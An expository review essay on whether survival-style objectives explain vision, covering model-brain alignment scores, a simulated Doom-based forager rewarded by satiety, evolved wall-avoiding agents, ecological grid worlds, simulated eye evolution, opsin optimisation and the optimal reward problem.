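A high alignment score shows that a weighted sum of a network's activity can recover much of the information about an image that the neurons carry, but it does not show that the network and the brain represent the image in the same way. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, trained eight networks directly on recordings from the primary visual cortex of freely moving mice. Two of the networks, which had the same training data and objective and differed only in architecture, predicted the neurons almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. The researchers then used the networks' internal activity to identify which of eight orientations a striped pattern had. They were right 77.6% of the time with the first network but only 61.4% with the second.

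The comparison can also make similar systems look different. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, trained several copies of a network based on Nayebi's mouse model, changing only the random starting point and the order of the images. With an ordinary weighted sum, the middle layers of the copies appeared only moderately similar. The cause was the activation function, which converts each unit's total input into its output along a curve. Reversing this function, fitting the weights and then reapplying the function made the copies match much more closely. The new method also distinguished between layers better.

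Thobani and colleagues propose comparing models with brains the way one would compare two animals. The method should be as strict as possible while still matching one animal's neurons to another's, and it should work in both directions. This is a sensible standard, because a network that contained everything in the mouse's cortex and a great deal more could predict the mouse's neurons well, even though those neurons would predict the network poorly.

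Even a network that met this standard might not explain much. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, distinguish a tool, which scientists use to make predictions, from a model, which expresses a theory of how something works. They judge a model by how well it predicts behaviour and how far it helps people understand that behaviour. By these criteria, they considered deep networks promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects.

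Inferring the objective that shaped a brain is even harder, because changing only a network's objective often changed its alignment with the brain little. In primates, networks trained on eight classes did about as well as those trained on 1,000, and in mice the contrastive objective added around 4 points. Training data, image resolution and the number of recordings all had substantial effects. In early visual areas, the objective may make almost no difference. Mehta and Bonner found that an untrained network best matched the macaque's primary visual cortex.

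Alignment is more useful for ruling objectives out than for confirming them. Networks trained on classes based on pixel values were poor models of primate vision, and networks trained on depth estimation were worse models of mouse vision than those trained on labels. Object recognition has passed this kind of test for the later areas of the primate visual system, where the correlation between alignment and accuracy is good evidence that those areas do something closely related to recognition. But recognising things also helps an animal survive, so an objective based on survival could lead to many of the same features.

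To separate the two, researchers would need to train the same network in the same surroundings on different objectives, then compare each version with the animal's brain. The rules of the mouse competition prevent this, because every agent has to learn the same task. But Schneider and colleagues point out that researchers can change the rewards in its virtual environment and add predator-like stimuli. An agent that had to escape predators as well as find the target would, like a mouse, have more reason to notice the rest of the landscape.

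## A simulated forager rewarded for staying fed

Sokoloski and colleagues gave their agent ten objects to look for, half of them poisonous, whereas agents in the mouse competition had only one. The agent would starve if it ate too little or chose badly, and nobody told it what any object was. The study directly attempts to use survival as the objective function for a model of vision, so it also shows how much the designers still had to specify.

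### The field, the food and the eye

The agent lives in a simulated grassy field under a blue sky, which was built with a research tool based on the computer game Doom. Its satiety runs from 0 to 100 and falls at a constant rate, and the agent dies when it reaches 0. The field contains five kinds of poison, which lower satiety by 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 points, and five kinds of food, which raise it by 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50, up to the maximum of 100. There is more food than poison at the start, but new food and poison then appear at the same rate, so poison makes up a growing share of the objects if the agent eats the food and leaves the poison.

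An agent that does nothing lasts 200 frames, or a little under six seconds at the game's normal speed. If it starts full, it must lose half a point of satiety per frame, so a 50-point food keeps it alive for another 100 frames.

The agent receives a colour image 160 pixels wide and 120 high. Its vision network has five convolutional stages, which follow the order of the early mammalian visual system: photoreceptors, bipolar cells, ganglion cells, the lateral geniculate nucleus (a relay between eye and cortex) and the primary visual cortex. In the standard version, these stages have 3, 16, 32, 32 and 64 filters. Further layers, the agent's "brain", control whether it turns left, right or not at all, and whether it moves forward, moves back or stands still.

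Sokoloski and colleagues compared feedforward brains, which react only to the current image, with recurrent brains, which also have a memory of earlier images. They tested each type with and without a hunger signal, a single extra input that gives the agent's current satiety. They trained each version three times. Most agents trained for 8 billion frames, or about seven years of play at normal speed.

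They also varied how hard the objects were to recognise, using four sets of pictures:

- **Apples:** every food is a red apple and every poison a blue one.
- **Striped patches:** eight patterns stand for the ten kinds of object. The two mildest poisons share a pattern, as do the two least nourishing foods.
- **Handwritten digits:** each kind of object has its own digit, in many people's handwriting.
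- **Photographs:** each kind of object has its own class from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs.

### Harder pictures and longer lives

An agent whose network could only compute weighted sums of its inputs survived fairly well with apples but poorly with everything else. An agent with an ordinary feedforward network survived much longer with stripes and digits, but barely longer with photographs, where agents without memory never lasted more than a few hundred frames, however many channels their vision had.

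Agents with memory lived longer on all four tasks. Extra channels in the vision network helped most when agents had memory and had to recognise photographs. This is probably because an agent sees an object many times as it walks towards it, and memory lets it combine several uncertain views. Without memory, agents on the two easiest tasks did better with smaller vision networks.

The reward was the same throughout, so the scenery determined how much vision the agent needed. This supports the ecological argument that a visual system can be understood only in relation to its niche.

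Sokoloski and colleagues measured recognition separately from survival by counting how often agents picked up each kind of object. An agent that could not tell them apart would pick up each kind 10% of the time. With apples, all the brains avoided poison equally well, but none could tell a 50-point food from a 10-point one. With stripes, agents mostly sought the best foods and avoided the worst poisons. The proportions moved closer to 10% with digits and closer still with photographs, especially for agents without memory.

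Better recognition did not explain all the differences in lifespan. Agents with a hunger signal lived much longer than those without one, although the signal had little systematic effect on which objects they chose. Agents with more complex brains, particularly those with a hunger signal, also lived longer with stripes than with apples, although apples are easier to recognise. The stripes showed how nourishing each food was, which is useful to an agent that can adjust its meals to its hunger.

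### Memory without thrift

Agents with a hunger signal often stopped in front of food and ate it later. They did this only when they were nearly full. Eating a 50-point food at a satiety of 80 raises satiety by only 20 and wastes the other 30. Agents with the signal stood still more than twice as often as those without it and wasted much less food on every task.

To find out what the agents' networks had learned, Sokoloski and colleagues examined each agent's estimate of value, which is the total reward it expects from its current situation:

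V(s) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

where s is the situation, Rₜ is the reward t steps later, and γ is the discount factor. They then tested how well two quantities predicted this estimate: the agent's satiety and the time until its next meal.

In feedforward agents without a hunger signal, the estimate depended mainly on the time until the next meal. Satiety did not predict it, because these agents could not sense how full they were. When they were given the signal, satiety became highly predictive, and together with the time until the next meal it explained about three quarters of the variation in the estimate. In agents with memory, these two factors explained only a moderate share of the variation, and the estimate also depended on other features of the surroundings that the researchers did not identify.

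Satiety also predicted the estimates of agents that had memory but no hunger signal, so these agents had evidently worked out how hungry they were. Yet they wasted more food than agents with neither memory nor a hunger signal, which surprised Sokoloski and colleagues.

An accurate estimate of value has to track satiety, because satiety is the reward it predicts. Some of what looks like a representation of bodily need may therefore follow from the designers' choice of reward. Training puts no such direct pressure on the part of the network that chooses movements, so finding a representation of hunger in the network is weak evidence that the agent uses it to decide when to eat.

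### A reward for being alive

Survival is the stated goal, but because the reward is satiety, an agent can receive more reward over a shorter life than a longer one. Without the discount γ, an agent that lives 1,000 frames at an average satiety of 80 receives a total reward of 80,000, while one that lives 1,500 frames at an average of 50 receives 75,000.

The two goals can also conflict over a single meal. Suppose an agent with a satiety of 60 finds a 50-point food. If it eats at once, it reaches 100 and wastes 10 points. If it waits 20 frames, its satiety falls to 50 and the same food fills it exactly. Waiting loses 40 points of reward per frame, or 800 in total. The agent then gains 10 points per frame over one that ate at once, so it needs 80 more frames to recover the loss. If it fills up again before then, the advantage disappears, because satiety can't exceed 100. An agent with plenty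 of food nearby should therefore eat immediately and waste some.

If the agent were instead rewarded only for survival, at 1 point per frame, its total reward would equal its lifespan. Waiting would add 20 frames to its reserve without reducing its reward, since a satiety of 50 is enough for another 100 frames. This reward would match the stated goal better but be harder to learn from, because a good meal would not affect the reward until much later.

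It would also leave most of the designers' choices in place. An agent that ate all ten kinds of object equally often would gain an average of 7.5 points per object, or 15 frames of life. One that ate only the five foods, equally often, would gain 30 points, or 60 frames. Telling food from poison therefore adds 45 frames per object. Doubling the harm from every poison would leave the reward unchanged, but the indiscriminate eater would then gain nothing on average and starve, so good vision would be far more valuable.

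The food values also determine which mistakes matter. The agent loses 50 frames if it mistakes the worst poison for a food, but nothing if it mistakes that poison for the next worst, because it should avoid both. The designers made up all ten values. They also chose the metabolic rate, the limit on satiety, the rate at which objects appear and the pictures on them, which give the vision network most of what it has to learn.

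So the stated goal is simple only because the simulated world defines the rest of the task. The same is true for a real animal, and this is a reasonable way to build a model. But the results apply to this simulated world, and applying them to a mouse would require including the foods and dangers a mouse actually encounters.

The field has no predators, so the agent never has to watch for them. On a poster about the project, Sokoloski and colleagues listed predators as a next step, along with an energy penalty for activity in the network. The penalty would test whether efficient coding appears by itself when an agent's food must also fuel its brain. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists changes to the group's code as late as July 2025, but the 2024 paper still appears to be the only full account of results.

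*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), from a different team, adds predators and has agents forage in a large arena where patches of food run out. According to the Kempner Institute, agents with memory learned to explore systematically, remember patches and plan ahead, without any component designed for planning. The study extends the finding that memory helps a forager, but it focused more on behaviour than on vision.

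### Is reward enough?

Sokoloski and colleagues justify their simple reward by citing *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities, including perception, serve to maximise reward. Its example is a squirrel that maximises satiation, which is almost the same as the simulated forager's reward. To stay fed, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves, so one simple goal in a complicated world could produce many abilities.

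They argue that this explains perception better than training on labelled examples does, because the harm from misclassifying a crocodile depends on whether the animal that sees it is walking or swimming, and because looking around has its own drawbacks. They cite early versions of the stripe experiments and of the study in which mice worked for milkshake as evidence that perception in some animals is consistent with maximising reward.

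TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the hypothesis is "so vague as to be almost meaningless", and that its supporters offer no specific evidence beyond observing that known solutions are consistent with it. The hypothesis risks being circular, because one can always invent a reward that an observed behaviour would maximise. Silver and colleagues accept this, but say they mean something stronger, which is that abilities will appear even when they aren't specified in the reward, and that many different rewards will produce similar abilities.

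The simulated forager provides modest evidence for the first half of that claim. Its networks learned to pick out several food objects at once from the background, although nobody rewarded them for finding object outlines. But they learned only what their world required. With apples, no agent learned to tell rich foods from poor ones because the pictures didn't show the difference. The simulation doesn't test the second half of the claim, because every agent had the same reward.

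Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to representing reward as a single number. Selection may have one objective, reproductive fitness, but the animals it produces have many drives, including hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Adding these up with fixed weights can exclude good compromises. Suppose an animal can feed in the open (scoring 10 for food and 0 for safety), hide (0 and 10) or feed at the edge of a wood (4 and 4). If food has weight w and safety 1 − w, the options are worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always worth at least 5, so no weights favour the edge of the wood, even if the animal needs at least 3 of each to live.

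This is a good argument against weighted sums, but not against all single rewards. A reward of 1 for staying alive and 0 for dying would favour the edge of the wood straight away. Vamplew and colleagues have a better reply to that proposal, which is that calling a squirrel's reward "survival" does not explain how the reward works or help anyone build a signal that would make an artificial agent behave like a squirrel. The designers of the simulated forager faced the same problem and solved it by choosing satiety.

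Vamplew and colleagues also note that a brain region involved in decisions represents food as more valuable when an animal is hungrier and drinking as more valuable when it is thirstier, so their relative value depends on the body's condition. The simulated forager has only one need, so it can't show whether a single reward works for several. Ten points of satiety are also worth the same reward whether the agent is nearly full or nearly starving. A closer model of an animal might use the approach in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014), which connects reward to keeping the body in balance.

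Other critics address different claims. *Reward is not enough* (2022) rejects reward maximisation even as a framework for studying intelligence. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) examine the older idea that every goal amounts to maximising expected total reward, and work out the conditions a goal must meet for it to hold. Even if survival meets those conditions, someone still has to choose the reward.

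### Agents bred to avoid walls

Selection offers another way to produce visual behaviour. Boots, Nundy and Purves (2007), in *Evolution of visually guided behavior in artificial agents*, bred agents that saw only a 16-by-16 grid of light intensities. A single layer of connections turned the 256 values into a turn and a step. Each agent made 300 moves in a walled arena, in ten runs of 30 from random starting points, and received a score for each run:

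fitness = (1 − c/m) × spread

where c is the number of collisions, m is the number of moves, and spread measures how widely the agent's positions varied. An agent that stood still would never hit a wall, but its spread, and so its fitness, would be close to zero.

Each population had 100 agents. The program favoured high scorers as parents, mixed each pair's connection strengths and added small mutations. Fitness rose quickly and levelled off after about 50 of the 200 generations. Agents that received random light values hardly improved. When the researchers gave an evolved agent the images that an identical agent was seeing elsewhere in the arena, its performance collapsed, which showed that the agents depended on images of their own surroundings.

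"Fitness" here is a task score. No agent could die early, and one collision in 30 moves lowered the score by only about 3%. If a collision had been fatal, selection would probably have favoured agents that kept further from the walls, and the same image would have led to a different movement.

The study is more informative about visual ambiguity. A tall wall far away can produce the same image as a low wall nearby, and the average image matched about three positions in the arena. Boots and colleagues built four distorted arenas with sloping floors and walls of uneven height. They modelled these on the Ames room, a crooked room that looks rectangular from one viewpoint. In the distorted arenas, agents that had evolved in an ordinary square arena kept too far from the tall walls and too close to the short ones, as if they were still in the square.

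Agents that evolved in two of the distorted arenas made similar errors in those same arenas. There, the most common source of an image was at the same distance as in the square arena, but other sources were spread widely on either side of that distance. In the other two arenas, where tall or short walls were most common, agents evolved different behaviour that suited the most common source. Boots and colleagues conclude that agents act on the most probable source of an image, and that human vision may do the same, which would explain why people misjudge an Ames room.

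An agent bred for accurate distance estimates would have made errors too, because a single image did not contain enough information to identify the correct distance. These errors are therefore not evidence that selection favours fitness over accuracy. The experiment also does not show whether agents act on the most probable source or weigh all the possible sources by their consequences. The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem depends on this difference. When the possible distances are spread evenly around the most common one, both rules lead to much the same behaviour. The two lopsided arenas could have distinguished the rules, but Boots and colleagues did not compare the agents' movements with the second rule's predictions.

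### Worlds with no reward at all

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) removed both the reward and the fitness formula in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. Their agents live on a grid of up to about a million squares and need water, energy and biomass, the material their bodies are made of. An agent that gathers enough can produce an offspring with a slightly mutated copy of its network. Agents die of hunger, thirst, attacks or old age. The largest populations exceeded 60,000, and most runs lasted 2 million steps.

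Agents reproduce within the simulated world, so the successful ones are those whose descendants are still there. Designers also don't have to choose weights for food and water, because running short of either can kill an agent.

To test the value of vision, the researchers compared agents that could see the seven by seven squares around them with agents that could not see. Both kinds could sense the resources in their own square and had a compass. The table shows average populations over four runs of each kind in an ocean world.

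| World size (squares) | Sighted population | Blind population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 1,092 | 848 | 1.3 |
| 256 × 256 | 4,213 | 2,473 | 1.7 |
| 512 × 512 | 16,345 | 7,323 | 2.2 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 63,198 | 22,788 | 2.8 |

Vision supported larger populations in worlds of every size, and its advantage grew with world size. In the 512-square world, sighted agents spent 26% of their actions moving and 53% eating, compared with 42% and 40% for blind agents. Sighted agents apparently used vision to find food with less wandering.

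Sighted agents also attacked less often than blind ones but killed more reliably, with about 0.75 deaths per attack against 0.38. This is less convincing evidence of visual hunting, because blind agents in smaller worlds sometimes had equally high kill rates. Bejjani and colleagues noticed that blind agents tended to crowd together, which would make even a random attack likely to hit another agent.

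Other runs illustrate Lewontin's point that selection need not improve a population when animals change their own surroundings. On a beach, agents without a compass wandered inland, could not find their way back to water and died. Their deaths left biomass on land that had come from the ocean, and the remaining population shrank. In the 256-square world, all four populations without a compass died out, while all four with one survived and began making trips inland to collect the biomass left by dead agents. No fixed score could have described success throughout such a run, because the deaths of earlier agents changed where the food was.

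Even without a reward, the designers influenced the agents' behaviour. The rules of the world determined which behaviour succeeded, as the food values did for the simulated forager. When Bejjani and colleagues halved the damage from an attack, agents attacked less and populations grew. When they made energy grow too slowly on the biomass, trips inland no longer emerged reliably. Mutation rates that were too high or too low led to extinction.

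The visual problem was also much simpler than the forager's. Agents looked down on a small coloured map of their surroundings, so they never had to recognise a photograph or judge distance from an ambiguous image. The study is therefore better evidence that vision is useful for survival than of how a visual system should process images.

Mutation also could not change how far an agent saw. The researchers set the range and tried three sizes. A view of three by three squares was little better than blindness, and nine by nine supported no larger a population than seven by seven. The researchers suggest that distant squares were of little use because the agents had no memory and had to choose each action from what they could see at that moment.

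## Simulated eyes evolved for different tasks

Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025), in *What if eye...?*, let mutation change the eye itself. Their agents start with one eye containing one light receptor, and over 50 or more generations they acquire more eyes, more receptors and, in one experiment, lenses. The researchers could change the task while keeping the rest of the procedure almost the same, which let them test whether the task affects which eyes evolve, an experiment biologists can't run on animals.

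### Two loops and three groups of genes

The program has an inner loop for learning and an outer loop for evolution. In the inner loop, each agent starts with an untrained neural network and trains on one task by reinforcement learning for up to a million time steps. The program then tests the agent in six more episodes and uses the average score as the agent's fitness.

Each generation in the outer loop has 16 agents. An algorithm called CMA-ES draws new designs at random and gradually shifts the range it draws from towards designs that scored well. Later generations inherit an agent's design but not what it learned. Selection therefore favours eyes that an agent can learn to use within its practice time. A better eye that needed ten times as much practice would probably lose to a worse one. Biologists call this influence of learning on genetic evolution the Baldwin effect.

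The genes fall into three groups. Morphological genes set the number of eyes, their placement around the agent's spherical body and the width of their view. Optical genes set the number of receptors, the size of the pupil, and the shape and refractive index of a transparent element in front of the receptors. Neural genes set the number of neurons and how many past images the agent remembers. Together they allow about 10²⁰ designs. Each gene specifies a trait directly, whereas a real eye depends on many genes acting together during development. Each experiment varied only some of the traits so that the researchers could see each trait's effect.

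The three tasks were navigation, detection and tracking. In navigation, the agent had to get through a maze as fast as possible without hitting the walls or the striped barriers. In detection, it had to reach one sphere, the "food", and avoid two similar ones, the "poison". All three spheres had the same fine pattern, and only the pattern's orientation distinguished the food. Tracking used the same kinds of object, but they moved.

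### A reward for learning and a score for selection

At each time step t, the agent receives the reward

navigation: λ(‖xₜ − x₀‖ − ‖xₜ₋₁ − x₀‖) + w_g + w_c

detection and tracking: −λ(‖xₜ − x_f‖ − ‖xₜ₋₁ − x_f‖) + w_g + w_a + w_c

where xₜ is the agent's position, x₀ its starting point, x_f the position of the food, and the double bars mean distance. The first term pays the agent for moving away from the start of the maze or towards the food. The others are zero except when the agent reaches its goal (w_g), reaches poison (w_a) or touches a wall (w_c). The version in *Science Advances* omits the minus sign in the second formula, which would reward agents for moving away from food. The sign is present in the preprint that Tiwary and colleagues posted in January 2025, and it matches their description of the task.

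Fitness uses the same formulas with different weights.

| Event | Reward in training | Score for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit of progress (λ) | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Reaching the goal (w_g) | 1 | 10 |
| Reaching poison (w_a) | −1 | −10 |
| Touching a wall (w_c) | −1 | −2 |

Tiwary and colleagues changed the weights between training and selection to make differences between agents stand out. This was a practical choice, although there is also a general theory of why reward and fitness should differ. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number would leave the ranking of agents unchanged, so the change matters only because the ratios between the weights differ. For example, a collision is penalised as heavily as poison in training, but only a fifth as heavily in selection. Suppose one agent moves 4 units closer to the food, touches a wall for one step and then reaches the food, while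 another moves 4 units closer and stops. Both earn 1 point in training, but in selection the first scores 14 and the second 6.

A training episode ends when the agent reaches food or poison. In the fitness test, the program instead replaces the object and the agent carries on, so the score depends on how many good and bad choices it makes in the time available.

### Wide vision for the maze, sharp vision for food

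Navigation agents first evolved many eyes with one receptor each, spread around the body somewhat like the facets of an insect's compound eye. From about the 15th generation, many evolved fewer eyes with more receptors in each. Most ended with seven eyes with four receptors each, covering 135 degrees in total. Detection agents ended with two forward-facing eyes, each with a square grid of 225 receptors.

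The total receptor counts, 28 for navigation and 450 for detection, exaggerate the difference between the two designs. The maze is essentially flat, so the researchers allowed navigation agents to add receptors only horizontally. In that direction, the navigation design has 28 receptors and the detection design has 30. Evolution mainly changed how the agents used them. Navigation agents spread them widely for a coarse view of the surroundings, while detection agents packed them into two detailed views of what lay ahead. This effect of the task was still clear, and it appeared in five runs with different random starting conditions.

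The comparison with real animals is looser. Tiwary and colleagues compare the navigation agents' eyes to those of Strepsiptera, an unusual group of insects in which each unit of the eye has several receptors and forms its own small image. The agents did not evolve the compound eyes of a typical flying insect, although Dan-Eric Nilsson, a Lund University biologist who co-wrote the study, said in a university press release that the artificial evolution "produces the same results as in real life". Tiwary and colleagues suggest that ordinary compound eyes lost because the simulation left out some of their likely advantages, such as how closely their units pack together and how the nervous system pools signals from neighbouring units.

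### From pinhole to lens

The second experiment kept the two eyes that had evolved for detection and changed their optics. The program calculates what the eye sees roughly as

image = r² × (blurred scene) + noise

where r is the radius of the pupil. Without a lens, light from each point in the scene spreads across many receptors, and a smaller pupil reduces this blur. But the noise stays the same, so halving the radius leaves only a quarter as much light to stand out against it.

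For the first 30 generations, only the pupil could mutate. It shrank from fully open to nearly a pinhole, and fitness then levelled off because the image was sharp but dark and noisy. These agents found food only occasionally, by chance. After that, the transparent element could mutate too. Performance fell at first, since most random shapes scatter light. Between generations 30 and 50 the shapes became slightly convex, and later they became proper lenses that focused light while the pupil stayed fairly wide. By generation 130 the agents could find food reliably.

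The agents evolved lenses because lenses helped them choose between similar objects, even though nobody rewarded them for a sharp image. This shows that selection for behaviour alone can improve an eye's optics. According to MIT's *A “scientific sandbox” lets researchers explore the evolution of vision systems*, the researchers turned the elements of a camera, including its lens and aperture, into adjustable settings. The transparent element was a grid of 16 numbers, and some combinations of those numbers formed a lens, which makes the result less surprising. A real lens had to evolve from living tissue, perhaps as the fluid inside the eye gradually became denser, and the simulation doesn't show how that happened.

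### A larger network behind a poor eye

Species with larger eyes tend to have larger brains, but the correlation doesn't show why. In the third experiment, Tiwary and colleagues varied the sharpness of the eyes, the size of the network and the length of its memory, then measured how well agents learned each task. They measured sharpness in cycles per degree, the number of pairs of light and dark stripes the eye can distinguish within one degree of view.

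When the eyes were sharp enough, performance L rose with the number of network connections N as a power law:

navigation: L = 0.00950 × N^0.69

detection: L = 0.00731 × N^0.74

tracking: L = 0.0243 × N^0.59

Doubling the network therefore multiplied performance by about 1.6, 1.7 and 1.5. The exponents in the preprint were 0.85, 0.85 and 0.43, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact values.

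With poor eyes, performance reached a limit that a larger network could not raise. Detection required sharper eyes than navigation or tracking did. As in the stripe experiments, a later stage can't restore lost distinctions, so if the patterns on food and poison blur into the same grey, the network can't tell them apart. The agent can move closer, but that takes time. An eye twice as sharp can make out the same pattern from about twice as far away, so the agent can choose earlier and collect more food.

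Memory could partly make up for a small network, particularly in tracking, where several simple images in a row show how an object is moving. But if all the images are too blurred, performance would presumably reach the same limit even with a longer memory.

This supports the idea that sharp eyes and large brains are most useful together, but it doesn't explain why many animals have neither. The reward and fitness formulas contain no penalty for extra receptors or neurons, which constantly use energy in a real animal. In nature, a small brain may be the better design because the animal can't get enough food to sustain a larger one.

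### One task as a stand-in for a way of life

Tiwary and colleagues selected each agent for its score on one task, in a world they had designed for it. No agent could starve or die of poison, whereas the simulated forager had to manage its hunger to stay alive. The experiments therefore show the effects of selection for task performance, not survival in a niche, although the researchers' website describes the agents as facing "survival pressures".

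The program uses the food's location to reward the agent for each step towards it, even if the agent's eyes are too poor to see the food. No animal receives such a signal. An agent that starts 8 units from the food can earn 2 points in training for the approach and only 1 for arriving.

Food and poison also have equal and opposite values. Ignoring the reward for progress, an agent should therefore approach an object whenever the chance that it is food is above 1/2. This is the same threshold as for accuracy in the rustle example, so the detection task resembles an accuracy test with food and poison as the labels, although the agent answers by moving. If poison scored −1,000, the threshold would be about 99%. Agents with blurred vision would then do best to avoid every sphere, and slightly sharper vision might not help until it made them nearly certain that a sphere was food.

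Tiwary and colleagues justify studying one task at a time by pointing out that animals face many demands at once. A honeybee judges its distance from obstacles by the apparent motion of its surroundings, which favours one eye design, but it also follows the body movements of other bees in the colony, which requires finer detail. It is hard to tell from the finished eye alone which demand produced which feature. Isolating the tasks shows what each would produce alone, and the researchers call these results "extreme cases". They propose combining tasks next, and adding predators and prey that evolve together.

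This is a good defence of the method, but it also limits the conclusions. An experiment with one task can show that the task is enough to produce a certain kind of eye, but not how animal eyes evolve when tasks conflict. An eye that serves two tasks may not be halfway between the eyes that serve each one. Dragonflies, for example, have wide compound eyes with regions of high resolution. It is still unknown whether the simulation would evolve something similar for an agent that had to both navigate and find food.

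Lauren Sumner-Rooney, an evolutionary biologist who did not take part in the study, called the approach "supercool" in O'Grady's news article *Why have so many different eyes evolved?* She said older models simulated vision separately from an animal's other abilities, while this one includes how animals learn about their world and so "much more closely approximates how biology really works". Her praise was for combining eyes with learning and behaviour, which the study does well, not for using the tasks as substitutes for an ecological niche.

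### Colour vision and measured pigments

A stand-in task is more convincing if it predicts something that biologists have measured independently. *Paleoinspired Vision* (2024) tries this with colour vision, which depends on opsins, light-sensitive proteins that each respond best to a particular wavelength. Biologists know these wavelengths for many living species, so the model's results can be compared with them.

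The model represents an opsin's sensitivity to light of wavelength λ as a bell curve

S(λ) ∝ exp(−(λ − λ_max)² / 2σ²)

where λ_max is the wavelength of greatest sensitivity and σ sets the width of the curve. An image passes through one or more of these simulated opsins and then into a neural network, which has to label each part of the scene, such as fruit or leaf. Training adjusts the network and λ_max together to improve the labels. It can move λ_max by at most 0.5 nanometres (nm) in each round, in imitation of the small effects of natural mutations. There is no population and no selection among individuals, only a gradual search for better scores.

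The objective here is task accuracy, and ecology guides the choice of task. Wild capuchin monkeys with three-colour vision eat conspicuous fruit more efficiently than those with two-colour vision, which suggests that separating fruit from leaves matters to a primate. *Paleoinspired Vision* claims only that a match with real opsins can show that a proposed pressure is sufficient to push opsins in a known direction. It does not equate the accuracy score with biological fitness.

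Primates gained three-colour vision when the gene for one opsin duplicated and the two copies diverged. In the simulation, two identical opsins started at 560 nm and separated to 547 and 582, close to the 540 and 580 that the study uses for primates. The separation was similar with six different networks on photographs of apple trees, and with both detecting and counting apples as the task, so the result doesn't depend on one network or one way of scoring.

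The result may depend on the photographs. They came from ordinary cameras, which record only red, green and blue, and an algorithm estimated the full range of wavelengths from those three values. *Paleoinspired Vision* acknowledges that this estimation could create false correlations. The method also risks circularity, because ordinary cameras imitate human colour vision, which is part of what the simulation is meant to explain.

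Optimising for accuracy alone did not produce realistic opsins either. When the researchers removed the bell curve and let the network weight wavelengths freely, it scored 49.4% on the primate task, compared with 48.0% for the realistic version, but its peaks were at 510, 530 and 570 nm. In a simulation of early mammals, which kept two of their ancestors' four opsins, the free version scored 29.0% and the realistic version 30.5%. The free version's peaks were both near 490 nm, while the realistic version's moved from 620 and 375 nm to 548 and 433 nm, within the ranges found in placental mammals. Much of the match with biology therefore came from the starting wavelengths and the limits on how they could change. This is a reasonable way to model evolution, which also has to start from what ancestors had, but the task explains less than the match suggests.

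The simulation of colour blindness shows how easily a stand-in task can seem to confirm a hypothesis. Some biologists think colour blindness persists in primates because it helps them find fruit in dim light. The table gives a score for how well fruit blended into the leaves under each kind of simulated vision, so lower scores are better. Scores are only comparable within a column.

| Simulated vision | Bright light | Dim light | Dimmer light |
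|---|---|---|---|
| Normal three-colour | 0.208 | 0.309 | 0.355 |
| Red-weak | 0.237 | 0.278 | 0.324 |
| Green-weak | 0.254 | 0.293 | 0.324 |
| Red-blind | 0.333 | 0.365 | 0.397 |
| Green-blind | 0.316 | 0.391 | 0.420 |

*Paleoinspired Vision* treats this as substantive support for the hypothesis, but only the mild deficiencies outperformed normal vision in dim light. Full red or green blindness did worse at every light level, which is evidence against the hypothesis in the animals it was meant to explain.

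The simulation's results best match squirrelfish, which live at various depths and have a single type of rod opsin, the kind that works in dim light. Across nine species, the opsin's peak sensitivity lies between 481 and 502 nm and tends to be bluer in species that live deeper. The simulation started from the estimated ancestral peak of 493 nm and filtered its images as seawater would. The simulated peak ended at 496 nm at the surface, 489 at 10 metres, 485 at 50 and 481 at 70, the last of which equals the measured peak of a deep-living species.

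The direction of the shift is more trustworthy than the exact figure. In a similar deep-sea simulation, the peak was still moving by more than 4 nm every 50 rounds when training stopped, so a close match may depend partly on when the researchers stop. The images showed the fronts of buildings with some plants and soil, which squirrelfish don't have to recognise. The shift appeared anyway, probably because water absorbs red light first and leaves mostly blue at depth. An opsin selected to catch as much light as possible would have shifted the same way, so the match can't show whether selection favoured recognising objects or just detecting light.

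## From fitness to reward, and from behaviour back to reward

Tiwary and colleagues chose by hand one set of weights for training their agents and another for selecting them. Animals also learn from something other than fitness, since they find food, water and warmth rewarding even when these don't lead to offspring.

Fitness would be a poor signal to learn from. A honeybee drone dies after mating, so it could never use that success to improve its behaviour. Even an animal that breeds many times has few offspring compared with the number of decisions it makes, and they arrive too late to show which decisions helped. An animal can't learn from its own death either, so it needs signals that come sooner and more often.

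### A reward for drinking

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the choice of these signals as a search, now known as the optimal reward problem:

r* = argmax ⟨F(h)⟩

where r is a reward function, h is the history of everything a learner observes and does in its lifetime when it learns from r, and F is the fitness of that history. The angle brackets again mean an average, here over the environments in which the learner might find itself. The best reward, r*, therefore depends on the learner and its environments as well as on fitness. The search includes the reward that simply copies fitness, so r* can never do worse than that one.

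They tested the idea on a simulated agent in a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms. One corner held food and another held water. These corners varied between agents but stayed fixed for each agent's life of 75,000 steps. Eating made the agent not hungry for one step, which added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after each drink it had a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again.

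The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard method that gradually estimates how much future reward each action leads to in each situation. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a fixed value to each combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best:

| Agent's state | Reward per step | Fitness per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 | 0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 | 0 |
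| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 | 1 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 | 1 |

A hungry agent loses 0.04 more reward per step when it is also thirsty. A drink lasts ten steps on average, so it saves the agent about 0.4, even if the agent never reaches the food. If the reward copies fitness instead, drinking earns nothing until the agent reaches the food and eats, and it may take many trips to learn that the drink made the meal possible.

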